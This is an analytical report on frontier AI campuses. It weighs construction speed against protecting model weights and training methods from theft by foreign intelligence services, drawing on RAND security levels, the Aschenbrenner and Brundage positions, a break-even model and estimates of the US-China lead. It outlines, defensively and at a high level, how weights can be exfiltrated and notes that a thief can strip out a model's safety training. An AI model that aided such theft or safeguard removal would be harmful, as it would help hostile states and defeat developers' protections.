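# Speed of construction versus protection against state theft at frontier AI campuses

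## Model weights, AI campuses and levels of protection

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Training produces a computer file, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want a copy. Keeping them out takes unusual buildings and hardware and strict rules for staff, and builders have to plan some of this years ahead. But the companies are racing each other to open the next site, and so are governments. The dispute is over how much speed or money to give up for protection.

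An AI campus is a single site with one or more data center buildings that train or run AI models. The largest now draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the computing equipment at the Amazon and Anthropic campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts of electricity on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a campus costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works.

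### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which training adjusts over enormous amounts of data until the model performs well. Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. RAND (2024) noted that the weights of frontier models already ran to terabytes and expected them to grow. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture, which a skilled team might infer from the weights, and chips to run the model on, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*,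 a talk on data centers and model weights, that the thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release.

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would if someone carried off a factory's machines. The owner also can't recall the copy. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. Two terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection.

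The large size of the weights file does help the defender. If the only cable out of the room carries one megabit per second, the same two terabytes take about six months to leave, while text answers to users are small enough to get through. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it cheap and very useful, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

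Encryption protects model weights on a disk or a cable, but chips need the weights unencrypted to run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, calls for weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, so that they are exposed only in its cores and memory. Current products fall short of that. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial threat models exclude attackers with physical access to the machine. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on walls, guards and the vetting of visitors. A working campus has more places to guard, because every group of chips that answers users loads its own copy of the weights.

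Algorithmic secrets are worth stealing as well as weights. They are unpublished methods for training and running models, and a person can carry them in memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at a workshop held for the report said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

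Stolen weights are usable immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A hardened building protects weights much better than training methods, because staff still know the methods when they leave work.

### The five security levels

RAND ranks levels of protection by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The measure for each level is roughly how many people and how much time and money the attacker puts into one operation.

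| Level | Attacker it should stop | Yardstick for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; the developer's own employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services on routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
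| SL5 | The same services on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most here. The same states are behind the attacks at both levels, but they give SL5 targets higher priority. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount an SL4-type operation more than a hundred times a year, but an SL5-type operation only against a handful of targets. Whether a campus needs SL5 therefore depends on whether a government counts its models among those few targets. Protection meant to withstand even an SL5-type operation is called state-level security.

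RAND defined its security levels cautiously. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. This caution reflected disagreement among the people RAND interviewed. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

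It is harder to say how far below that level the developers stood, because they do not publish their security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft standard, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. That was one informed person's estimate, and it is now a year and a half old.

The levels also apply separately to different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets against the same five attackers, and they think a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights but settle for level 2 on secrets. A claim that a company "is at SL3" is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which assets it covers.

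### The order of construction

The usual measure of building speed is time to power, the time from project approval to running chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts it at about 24 months for a typical large American project of 100 megawatts, not counting the earlier work of finding land and getting permission to use it. The best projects go faster. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

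Developers choose a site first, largely based on power. In the United States they favor places like Texas, with plentiful natural gas and light regulation, and care much less about distance from users. Security is cheapest to include at this stage. The draft SL5 standard calls for rings of control around the sensitive rooms, such as fences and guarded approaches, and a builder needs enough land and a suitable layout for them.

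Next the developer arranges power through a grid connection, on-site gas turbines, or often both. Then crews clear the land and put up the shell. Builders have the most to do for state-level security at this stage, because shielding against stray radio signals belongs in the walls, floor and ceiling, and the power supply needs conditioning so that nobody can read the chips' activity from the power line.

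Cooling makes an AI campus harder to protect. A rack of current AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, so liquid has to carry the heat away through metal plates on the chips and out to large units beside the building or on its roof. The pipes pass through walls that should have no holes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows that the outdoor equipment is plainly visible on satellite images, so a gigawatt campus can't rely on keeping its location secret.

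Chips are installed last when a campus is built. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. But the chips' security is determined long before they arrive, because protective features take years to develop and a developer has to press the manufacturer for them before the chip design is final.

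Campuses open in stages, so construction and operation overlap. The Abilene campus received its first NVIDIA chips in June 2025, and about 3,000 workers were on the site in July. Vetting thousands of people from many contractors is hard, and it is harder when some of them work next to halls that already hold models.

A security measure delays a campus's opening only if everything else is ready before it. If the campus is still waiting for its grid connection, shielded walls that take two extra months may not delay the opening. Such waits are common. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26 percent of 110 data center projects due in 2025 ran late, and cites a forecast that 30 to 50 percent would slip in 2026 for lack of power and grid equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers building by building, dismisses claims that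 half of the 2026 projects are late, but agrees that some projects are delayed or cancelled. Security work can therefore sometimes be done during other delays, but this can't be counted on at every site.

The slack also helps only a builder who decides on protection early, because adding it after design or construction is a retrofit. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn that developers cannot retrofit the slowest items at short notice, so they wrote their first draft around those items.

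### Three kinds of cost

People who say that security is too expensive may mean any of three things, and each needs a separate answer.

One cost of protection is the money spent on shielding, guards, special hardware and duplicate suppliers. These sums are large, but small relative to the total price of a campus. If hardening raised construction costs by a tenth (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would add $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 3 percent of the total price.

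Protection can also delay a campus's opening. An unfinished campus earns no revenue and trains no models, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that delay was the most important influence on a data center's returns, ahead of electricity prices and taxes. Extra spending can recover some of this time, for instance by paying for crews to work in parallel, but not time lost waiting for a chip feature that does not exist yet.

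The third begins when the campus opens and continues for as long as it operates. The draft standard bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the most sensitive weights, so researchers who want to try an idea there must first have their code tested and signed. To make this less restrictive, the standard allows experiments under looser rules in a neighboring part of the network. Protecting algorithmic secrets restricts work even more, because the rules then have to cover conversations and documents as well as machines. At the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, limits on travel and even living quarters on site. Thiergart expects that the strict compartmentalization used in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to live near the chips.

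Ongoing slowdowns in research are easy to underrate. If a campus opens three months late and the developer's whole research program has to wait for it, the developer loses three months once. Rules that slow research by a tenth cause the same loss after two and a half years, and the loss keeps growing while the rules remain in place.

However, a developer can postpone the security rules but not the physical construction. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to prepare the slow physical and hardware work now, so that they could switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. Most of the slowdown in daily research would then come only when someone judged that the threat justified it.

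### Two positions and two races

Both sides want to preserve the front-runner's lead, meaning the number of months a rival would need to match its current capability. Those who put protection first argue that a rival who stole the weights would gain that capability immediately, so an unprotected lead is worth very little. Those who put speed first argue that rivals will use every month a developer spends on hardening to catch up, so the developer would certainly lose some of its lead to prevent a theft that might never happen.

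"Rival" here means both competing companies and competing countries, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe both pressures. A company that opens a campus earlier gets a stronger model, which brings more customers, more revenue and better tools for building the next model. Between countries, they argue that where the computing power is located will shape who controls AI and how armies and police use it. They want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, which American developers lead by months rather than years.

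A security rule that applies to every American developer can relieve the commercial pressure to build quickly without relieving the national pressure. A developer that pauses alone to harden its campus may lose customers to its American competitors, while the country's lead hardly changes. If the government makes all of them harden their campuses, their domestic ranking can stay much the same, but the whole group may lose time against China. When a foreign service steals a company's weights, the company loses valuable property, but much of the military and political damage falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy less protection than its government would want.

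## The strategic argument over whether theft would erase a lead

Whether protection is worth a delay depends mostly on how much of the American lead a successful theft would destroy. Opinions range from a few months of it to all of it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protection in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers within a few years. A company with such a system could run many copies at once and have them improve the methods behind the next model, which would then do the research even better. Aschenbrenner thinks this feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion, would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

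He thought a theft just before that point would do the most damage. He granted that China would have gained little from GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them. But a thief could use a stolen automated researcher to work on its own models. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind the day before, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

Aschenbrenner then takes up the complaint that strict security would slow American labs. If it slowed them by a tenth, the country would still keep a lead that grows at 90 percent of full speed, whereas it would keep no lead if the labs ran at full speed and spies took everything instantly. He is thinking here more of research methods than of model weights, and in 2024 he considered the methods more urgent to protect. He thought they were worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and he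 expected the labs to leak the most important ones within 12 to 24 months. Much of the slowdown he defends would therefore come from vetting, monitoring and separating staff, and only part of it from hardening buildings.

He also argues that waiting makes protection more disruptive, because secure data centers and chips take years to develop. He expects Washington will eventually find the situation unbearable and order a crackdown, which would disrupt research far more than gradual tightening if little security was already in place. An unprepared developer could then carry on and let China take the weights, or stop until the security was ready and perhaps lose the lead. He thought gradual tightening was feasible because he doubted that China's leaders had yet grasped what was at stake, so American defenses only had to improve faster than Chinese espionage intensified.

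Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that commercial pressure keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, since the country would gain if every lab accepted the friction, and concludes that the labs have to slow down together.

Aschenbrenner considers it reckless to think, as some people do, that the United States would stay ahead even after a leak by moving faster. China might build power plants and data centers more quickly and push through an intelligence explosion with less caution, so a model of equal quality could be enough for it to win. A narrow American win would also be dangerous. In a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he describes a country "cashing in" part of its lead, for instance by pausing for six months to make sure it can control its systems. That would be possible with a lead of two years but not with a lead of two months.

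*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that until American labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." The report draws on an investigation of security at American labs and data centers by Harris and Harris's company, Gladstone AI. National security professionals they interviewed described how the race might end. An American lab that has led for years comes close to superintelligence, and China notices and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then sabotages the lab in ways that are hard to trace, and Chinese companies overtake it in the final weeks of the race.

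*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the AI race games it covers. The thefts were often secret, and players who had neglected security learned near the end that their earlier successes might no longer matter. Games reflect what their players and designers find plausible, so this is weak evidence about what real states would do.

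Taken literally, the Gladstone claim is too strong. American developers still lead Chinese ones by months, so either spies have not taken everything or they cannot fully use what they took. But the claim can also mean that the lead lasts only as long as China chooses not to take it, and a measured gap in published models does not refute that. The most valuable targets are models that nobody outside the company has used. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* makes this point about future releases still in testing and specialized models that companies use for their own research. As the gap in public models narrows, a rival has more reason to steal these.

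### How much of a lead survives a theft

A thief who copies the world's best model may still trail its owner, because the thief may lack the chips to run it widely or the know-how to improve it, and the owner may already be training the next version. The residual lead is the share of the owner's lead that survives the theft. In Aschenbrenner's argument, it is zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more cautiously in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that steals weights can catch up if it is skilled enough at using and further developing the model.

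The early nuclear arms race, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes in detail, is a rough historical test of whether theft erases a lead. In one of the most successful espionage operations in history, Soviet spies delivered some 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources. The Soviet Union tested a copy of that bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, thought it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By his estimate, the theft cut the American lead from six or seven years to four, leaving roughly 60 percent of it.

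Even that may overstate what the spies achieved. The historian Michael Gordin notes that Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, and he leaves open whether they saved any time. The material did spare them a good deal of uncertainty. A modest gain in time or confidence can still change what risks a government will take. In 1948 Stalin turned down a North Korean request to back an invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans.

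The analogy with the stolen bomb design fits algorithmic secrets better than model weights. A bomb design is a set of instructions, and the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium to use it. Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb, since the thief can run them the same day and see immediately whether they work. Chips are like uranium, whose supply the Western allies tried to control. That effort partly failed because the stolen design showed the Soviets how to build a bomb from plutonium, which they could make from poor ore. A stolen model or method that needs less computing power could weaken chip export controls in the same way.

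### The case for speed

In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes the opposing view with some sympathy before rejecting it. The people he calls "security doomers" think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it.

There is good reason to think a developer could pay for full hardening and still lose the model weights. An attacker can try many ways in and needs to succeed only once. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars, worked even though Iran guarded the site closely. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government.

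The main drawback of tighter security is lost speed. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if a company compartmentalizes its research, fewer people look at each problem. Brundage calls a 50 percent slowdown untenable for a company whose closest competitor is a few months behind, and says the same of rules that drive researchers to a nearby rival. Clearances for everyone are out of the question because too many key people are not citizens. He describes the cost of some extreme measures as "potentially infinite because they could eliminate the very advantage" they are supposed to protect.

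Rivals also have easier ways to catch up than theft. They can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation and requires no access to the weights, or hire people who know the developer's methods. Together, these points make a serious argument against delaying construction to improve security. A delay helps every rival, including those who would never steal anything. Theft may happen despite the protection, and the thief will still need chips afterwards. If distillation and hiring then close much of the gap anyway, the developer has given up months of its lead to protect an advantage it was already losing.

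Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the most important models. Weights are large files that almost nobody needs to access directly, including most researchers at the company that owns them. Staff can query and even fine-tune the model through a controlled interface. So he thinks engineers can build a data center that lets ordinary traffic through but makes it very hard to take the weights out. He points to the private keys that underpin secure communication on the internet, which their owners routinely keep safe even though billions of people rely on them and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

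He replies that the effect of distillation is easy to exaggerate, since in early 2025 the best-known suspected case had still produced a weaker model than OpenAI's best. To address cost, he wants governments and companies to fund the research jointly and publish the results, so that no developer has to work everything out alone. His two priorities are hardware that keeps weights encrypted while chips use them and well-documented designs for the controlled interface. A company could then adjust the balance between security and convenience, and leave its less sensitive models under ordinary protection.

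This reply deals well with the fear of slower research, since most researchers would notice little if the weights sat behind an interface they already use. It does less about construction delay, because Brundage doesn't estimate how long the physical work takes and admits that the encryption hardware of early 2025 could not yet handle full-size models. It also leaves a disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who thinks companies can keep algorithmic secrets too. He argues that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and that Wall Street trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. If he is right that the methods are worth more than the weights, a campus built to Brundage's specification would protect the less valuable asset.

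### The estimate of 1 to 2 percent

Participants in this debate sometimes cite an estimate from the debate over AI safety laws. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated what such laws would cost American developers. He started from two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, or about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected a next-generation model to cost to train. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for rules that might follow, such as requirements for outside audits and chips that report their location.

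Alexander said the United States had about ten times China's computing power and equated that advantage with a lead of one to two years. A 2 percent cost increase would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. If every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same one to two years, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander's estimate of 1 to 2 percent covers testing, disclosure, whistleblower protection, audits and chip location. It leaves out shielded walls, guards, special hardware and restrictions on daily research, so it does not measure the cost of keeping out foreign intelligence services. He mentions security only as a possible benefit, crediting SB 53, a California safety law, with pressing companies to report how they secure unreleased weights.

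Strange Loop Canon's rebuttal, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, criticizes the method because budgets leave out what it calls coordination friction, the time everyone else loses when a new group of people has to approve their work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department. That is 2.5 percent of the staff, but the rebuttal judges the strain on the business to be far greater, without measuring it. Still, the mechanism is familiar, and it applies more strongly to security than to safety testing. A few specialists can test a finished model while their colleagues work on something else, but access rules affect every researcher who works with the weights, every day.

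The rebuttal also questions the benefit of keeping spies out, which helps the United States only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on espionage. That did not seem to be the case at the time to the rebuttal's author, who still agreed that developers should protect their weights better. In this analysis, how much a small slowdown matters depends on whether AI starts to improve itself and whether the race is close at that point. If both are true, every month matters. Aschenbrenner argues for protection from the same premise, while the rebuttal warns against anything that slows American labs.

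### A simple model of the trade

A simple algebraic model shows which assumptions drive the disagreement. The model is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are round numbers rather than measurements.

Suppose the front-runner has a lead of L months over one rival. Protection delays the front-runner by d months. The chance that the rival steals the weights is p₀ without protection and p₁ with it. After a theft a share r of the lead survives. The expected lead in each case is then:

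Without protection: L × (1 − p₀(1 − r))

With protection: (L − d) × (1 − p₁(1 − r))

Protection is worth its delay if the second number is larger. The two are equal at the break-even delay, the longest delay that still leaves the expected lead no smaller than building without protection:

d = L × (p₀ − p₁)(1 − r) ÷ (1 − p₁(1 − r))

A developer with an 8-month lead might face a 50 percent chance of theft without protection and a 10 percent chance with it. If a quarter of the lead survives a theft, the developer can expect to keep 5 months without protection. With protection, it can expect to keep 92.5 percent of the lead that remains after the delay protection causes, so it comes out ahead if that delay is shorter than about 2.6 months. If three quarters of the lead survives, the break-even delay falls to about 0.8 months. The table gives the result in months for other assumptions, still with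 an 8-month lead.

| Chance of theft without and with protection | None of the lead survives | A quarter survives | Half survives | Three quarters survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 90% and 10% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% and 60% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90 percent with zero is the most favorable case for protection that the formula allows. It assumes that theft is certain without protection, that protection never fails, and that a theft erases the whole lead. Under those assumptions, any delay shorter than the lead is worth accepting. Under milder ones, a 10 percent slowdown is harder to justify. Over three years it adds up to a delay of 3.6 months, which is more than the break-even delay in every column of the table's first row. Such a slowdown would do more harm than good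 after about 26 months if a quarter of the lead survived a theft, and after about 8 months if three quarters survived. This favors Brundage's narrower program, which protects the weights and leaves most research alone.

Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's scenario would reply that 50 percent is far too low for a theft that a major power has made its top priority. A security expert he consulted thought that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could push the chance below 10 percent. The third row of the table roughly represents the private effort, which lowers the chance of theft from 90 to 60 percent. Even this protection justifies a delay of more than three months if a theft would erase at least three quarters of the lead. Without it, the developer would probably lose most of its lead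 anyway, so it gives up little by waiting.

The break-even delay is also proportional to the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments should not give up AI safeguards for speed, because leads in AI disappear within months. That is a fair point against haste, but a short lead weakens the case for waiting just as much. If the lead is 3 months instead of 8, the break-even delay in the first example falls from 2.6 months to about one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers who cannot prevent theft are unlikely ever to build up a large lead, which makes the race less worth running.

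The model includes only one thief, which is an important omission. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and the harm a rogue state could do with a stolen AI model does not depend on how many months behind the state is. Protection that keeps out weaker thieves may be worth having even if the strongest gets through.

It also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, although some uses of a lead need a minimum length. Suppose hardening delays the developer by 2.5 months in the first example, close to the break-even point. The protected developer has a 90 percent chance of a 5.5-month lead, while the unprotected one has an even chance of keeping all 8 months or only 2. If the country needs a six-month pause to make its systems safe, only the unprotected developer has a chance of a long enough lead. If it needs four months, protection raises the chance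 from 50 to 90 percent. Military advantage may also depend on a minimum lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that AI would allow one country to dominate another only if it were many steps ahead. If so, a lead of a few months has little military value with or without theft.

Finally, the model leaves out what the front-runner does with its lead. A secure lead gives the front-runner time to work on safety, but it protects against accidents only if the front-runner uses that time to do so. In a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarizes, the danger is greatest when the competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are close together. In a later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, however, a hostile competitor that is far behind may cut corners on safety because it sees no other way to win, and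 a narrower gap can make it more careful.

### Why companies would have to slow down together

By the same arithmetic, the break-even delay for a company considering only its own interests is close to zero, because it would keep nearly all of its lead over its American competitors if China stole its weights. The company would still lose something if a Chinese firm sold a copy of its model cheaply.

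A former OpenAI researcher was harsher, telling Harris and Harris he guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the risk and did not care, because the government would at most punish them lightly for bad security, whereas if they fell behind they would lose their power. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Brundage offers a less cynical explanation. A company may be hacked without the public finding out, in which case it faces no consequences for the damage to its users and to national security.

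A government can impose a security rule on everyone, or it can reward security with faster construction rather than money. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would let developers quickly build clusters of 5 gigawatts or more in designated regions. Under the version on rebuilding.tech, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, the US government would speed up permits, clear supply bottlenecks and help finance new power plants, and in return it would require security against attacks by nation-states. The speaker in *Compute in America*, a talk on the same plan, called the shortage of secure data centers a market failure and saw energy policy as the way to fix it.

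In the model, only the delay that remains after the government's help matters. If hardening adds three months to a project and faster permits save three, the developer loses no time against either its competitors or China. Skeptics could point out that the country would build faster still if the government granted the permits without the security conditions. But the government would then give up its best means of persuading companies to protect something when they would bear only part of the harm from losing it.

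### Secrecy, rivalry and sabotage

Both sides so far have taken the race for granted, but other critics fear that locking down American AI would make it worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does best if it races alone, next best if nobody races, worse if both race, and worst if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side decides. They object that one country's choice affects the other's, so it can't treat its rival's behavior as fixed. They add that racing encourages secrecy, which denies the public the information it needs to hold developers to account.

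Secrecy is also hard to undo. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's finding that controls on nuclear information outlasted their purpose and did not reliably stop the technology from spreading. Vetting can backfire too. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once opposed openness because he expected it to fuel a race. He explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he changed his mind because the race is, to a significant extent, happening anyway, and a serious slowdown would require countries to coordinate.

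Espionage also damages relations, however. The exposure of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chances of placing nuclear weapons under international control. A developer that leaves its weights exposed for the sake of openness risks a similar incident, which would make cooperation harder.

A more specific objection concerns deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the threat of this keeps everyone from trying. The threat works only if states can monitor and reach their rivals' projects. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the major projects would therefore have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but vulnerable enough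 for other states to monitor and sabotage. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, ask whether countries should agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar restraint in 1972, when they limited their missile defenses so that each would remain open to retaliation.

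By this logic, a campus at SL5 could be destabilizing, because a rival that can no longer see inside may assume the worst and attack early. But rivals may already lack the visibility the theory requires. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, both the United States and China are prone to miss real advances or to mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the whole scheme. Since this form of deterrence may never work, it is a weak reason to leave a nation's most valuable models open to theft.

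People who hope for agreements to limit AI also have reasons to want secure weights. Barnett and Scher warn that theft would spread dangerous models and complicate international coordination, since each new holder of the weights is another party that has to comply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list protection against weight theft among the measures governments would need to start developing early. Inspectors checking how a country uses a model need to know where every copy is running, which is feasible if the weights cannot leave a known data center but nearly impossible once copies are circulating. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that strong weight security combined with strict chip export controls might make an agreement unnecessary for a while, because frontier development would then stay in the United States, where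 domestic law could govern it. Aschenbrenner thinks such treaties would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out, and he relies instead on a secure American lead to enforce limits on others.

Some equipment could serve both security and inspection. Scher and Thiergart discuss capping the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer text questions but can't join other sites in a large training run. A cap on outgoing data also slows anyone trying to steal the weights. They propose secure hardware that would let one country test another's model without obtaining a copy, though they doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. They point out that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

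Protecting the weights would not make a campus immune to sabotage either. Barnett and Scher's examples include interference with a data center's power supply and military strikes, and a shielded hall still depends on power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Protection against theft would mainly hide how capable the models have become. Governments that wanted rivals to know this could let inspectors test the models on site without taking a copy.

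## The measured lead over Chinese developers and the effect of copying

How much delay is worth accepting for protection depends on the size of the American lead over Chinese developers. Estimates of that lead run from a few weeks to almost a year, mostly because people measure different things.

### Estimates of the lead

David Sacks, who formerly ran White House AI policy, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had earlier put the gap at seven to ten months. Chris McGuire, a fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimated it at six to eight months at the end of July.

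Other estimates come from tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI combines the results of many public tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used that index and a second one to compare Kimi K3 with frontier US models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was probably the most capable Chinese model. The blogger thezvi gave an overall judgment of the same model in *On Kimi K3*.

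| Estimate by | Chinese models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Its own tests | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Sacks | June 2026 | Judgment | 6 to 9 |
| McGuire | July 2026 | Judgment | 6 to 8 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Judgment | At least 4, probably 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5.3 |
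| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |

The lead looks smaller when measured as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent by October. But a model that scores 3 percent lower may be weeks or many months behind, depending on how fast scores are rising. On tests with a maximum score, strong models also bunch together near the top, where the last few points are the hardest to gain.

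The choice of tests explains why scaling01 got such different answers for the same model. Kimi K3 is good at short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. For its own index, Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best explains a model's results. On that scale, Kimi K3 falls between two OpenAI models released four to five months earlier.

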